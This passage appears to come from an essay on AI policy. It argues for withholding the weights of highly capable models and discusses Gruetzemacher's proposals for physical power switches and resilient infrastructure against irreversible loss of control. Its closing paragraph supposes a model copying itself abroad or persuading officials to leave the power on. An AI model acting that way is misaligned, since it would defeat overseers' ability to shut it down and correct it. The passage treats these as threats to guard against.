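Publishing the weights of a highly capable model is like running a reactor with the hatch open. This comparison is an inference, but the same standard seems appropriate when the harm could be catastrophic. The developer would have to show that such harm is physically impossible, or show with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely, even after other people have retrained the model or given it better tools. That may be possible for a small model with limited abilities. For the strongest models, nobody can show impossibility, and the record is too short to support high confidence, so the developer would have to withhold the weights.

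Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes losses of control that would be extremely costly to reverse from those that would be impossible to reverse. A response plan is useful only for the first kind. For the second, he recommends changing conditions beforehand so that recovery becomes possible, for instance by giving people physical power-supply controls that no software can override. He also wants more resilient supplies of food, medicine and electricity, so that a shutdown would do less damage and officials would be more willing to order one in time.

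Gruetzemacher argues that these measures are politically easier than slowing AI development, which is probably true of the cheaper ones. They would also be useful in a cyber attack or a natural disaster, so a government need not believe in a hostile AI to pay for them. But a physical switch protects people only if someone recognises the danger in time. The switch could be useless against a model that had already copied itself to computers in many countries or persuaded officials to leave the power on. When a developer cannot rule out a loss of this kind, it has to halt before the loss occurs, because it may have no chance afterwards to audit the model and repair the safeguards.
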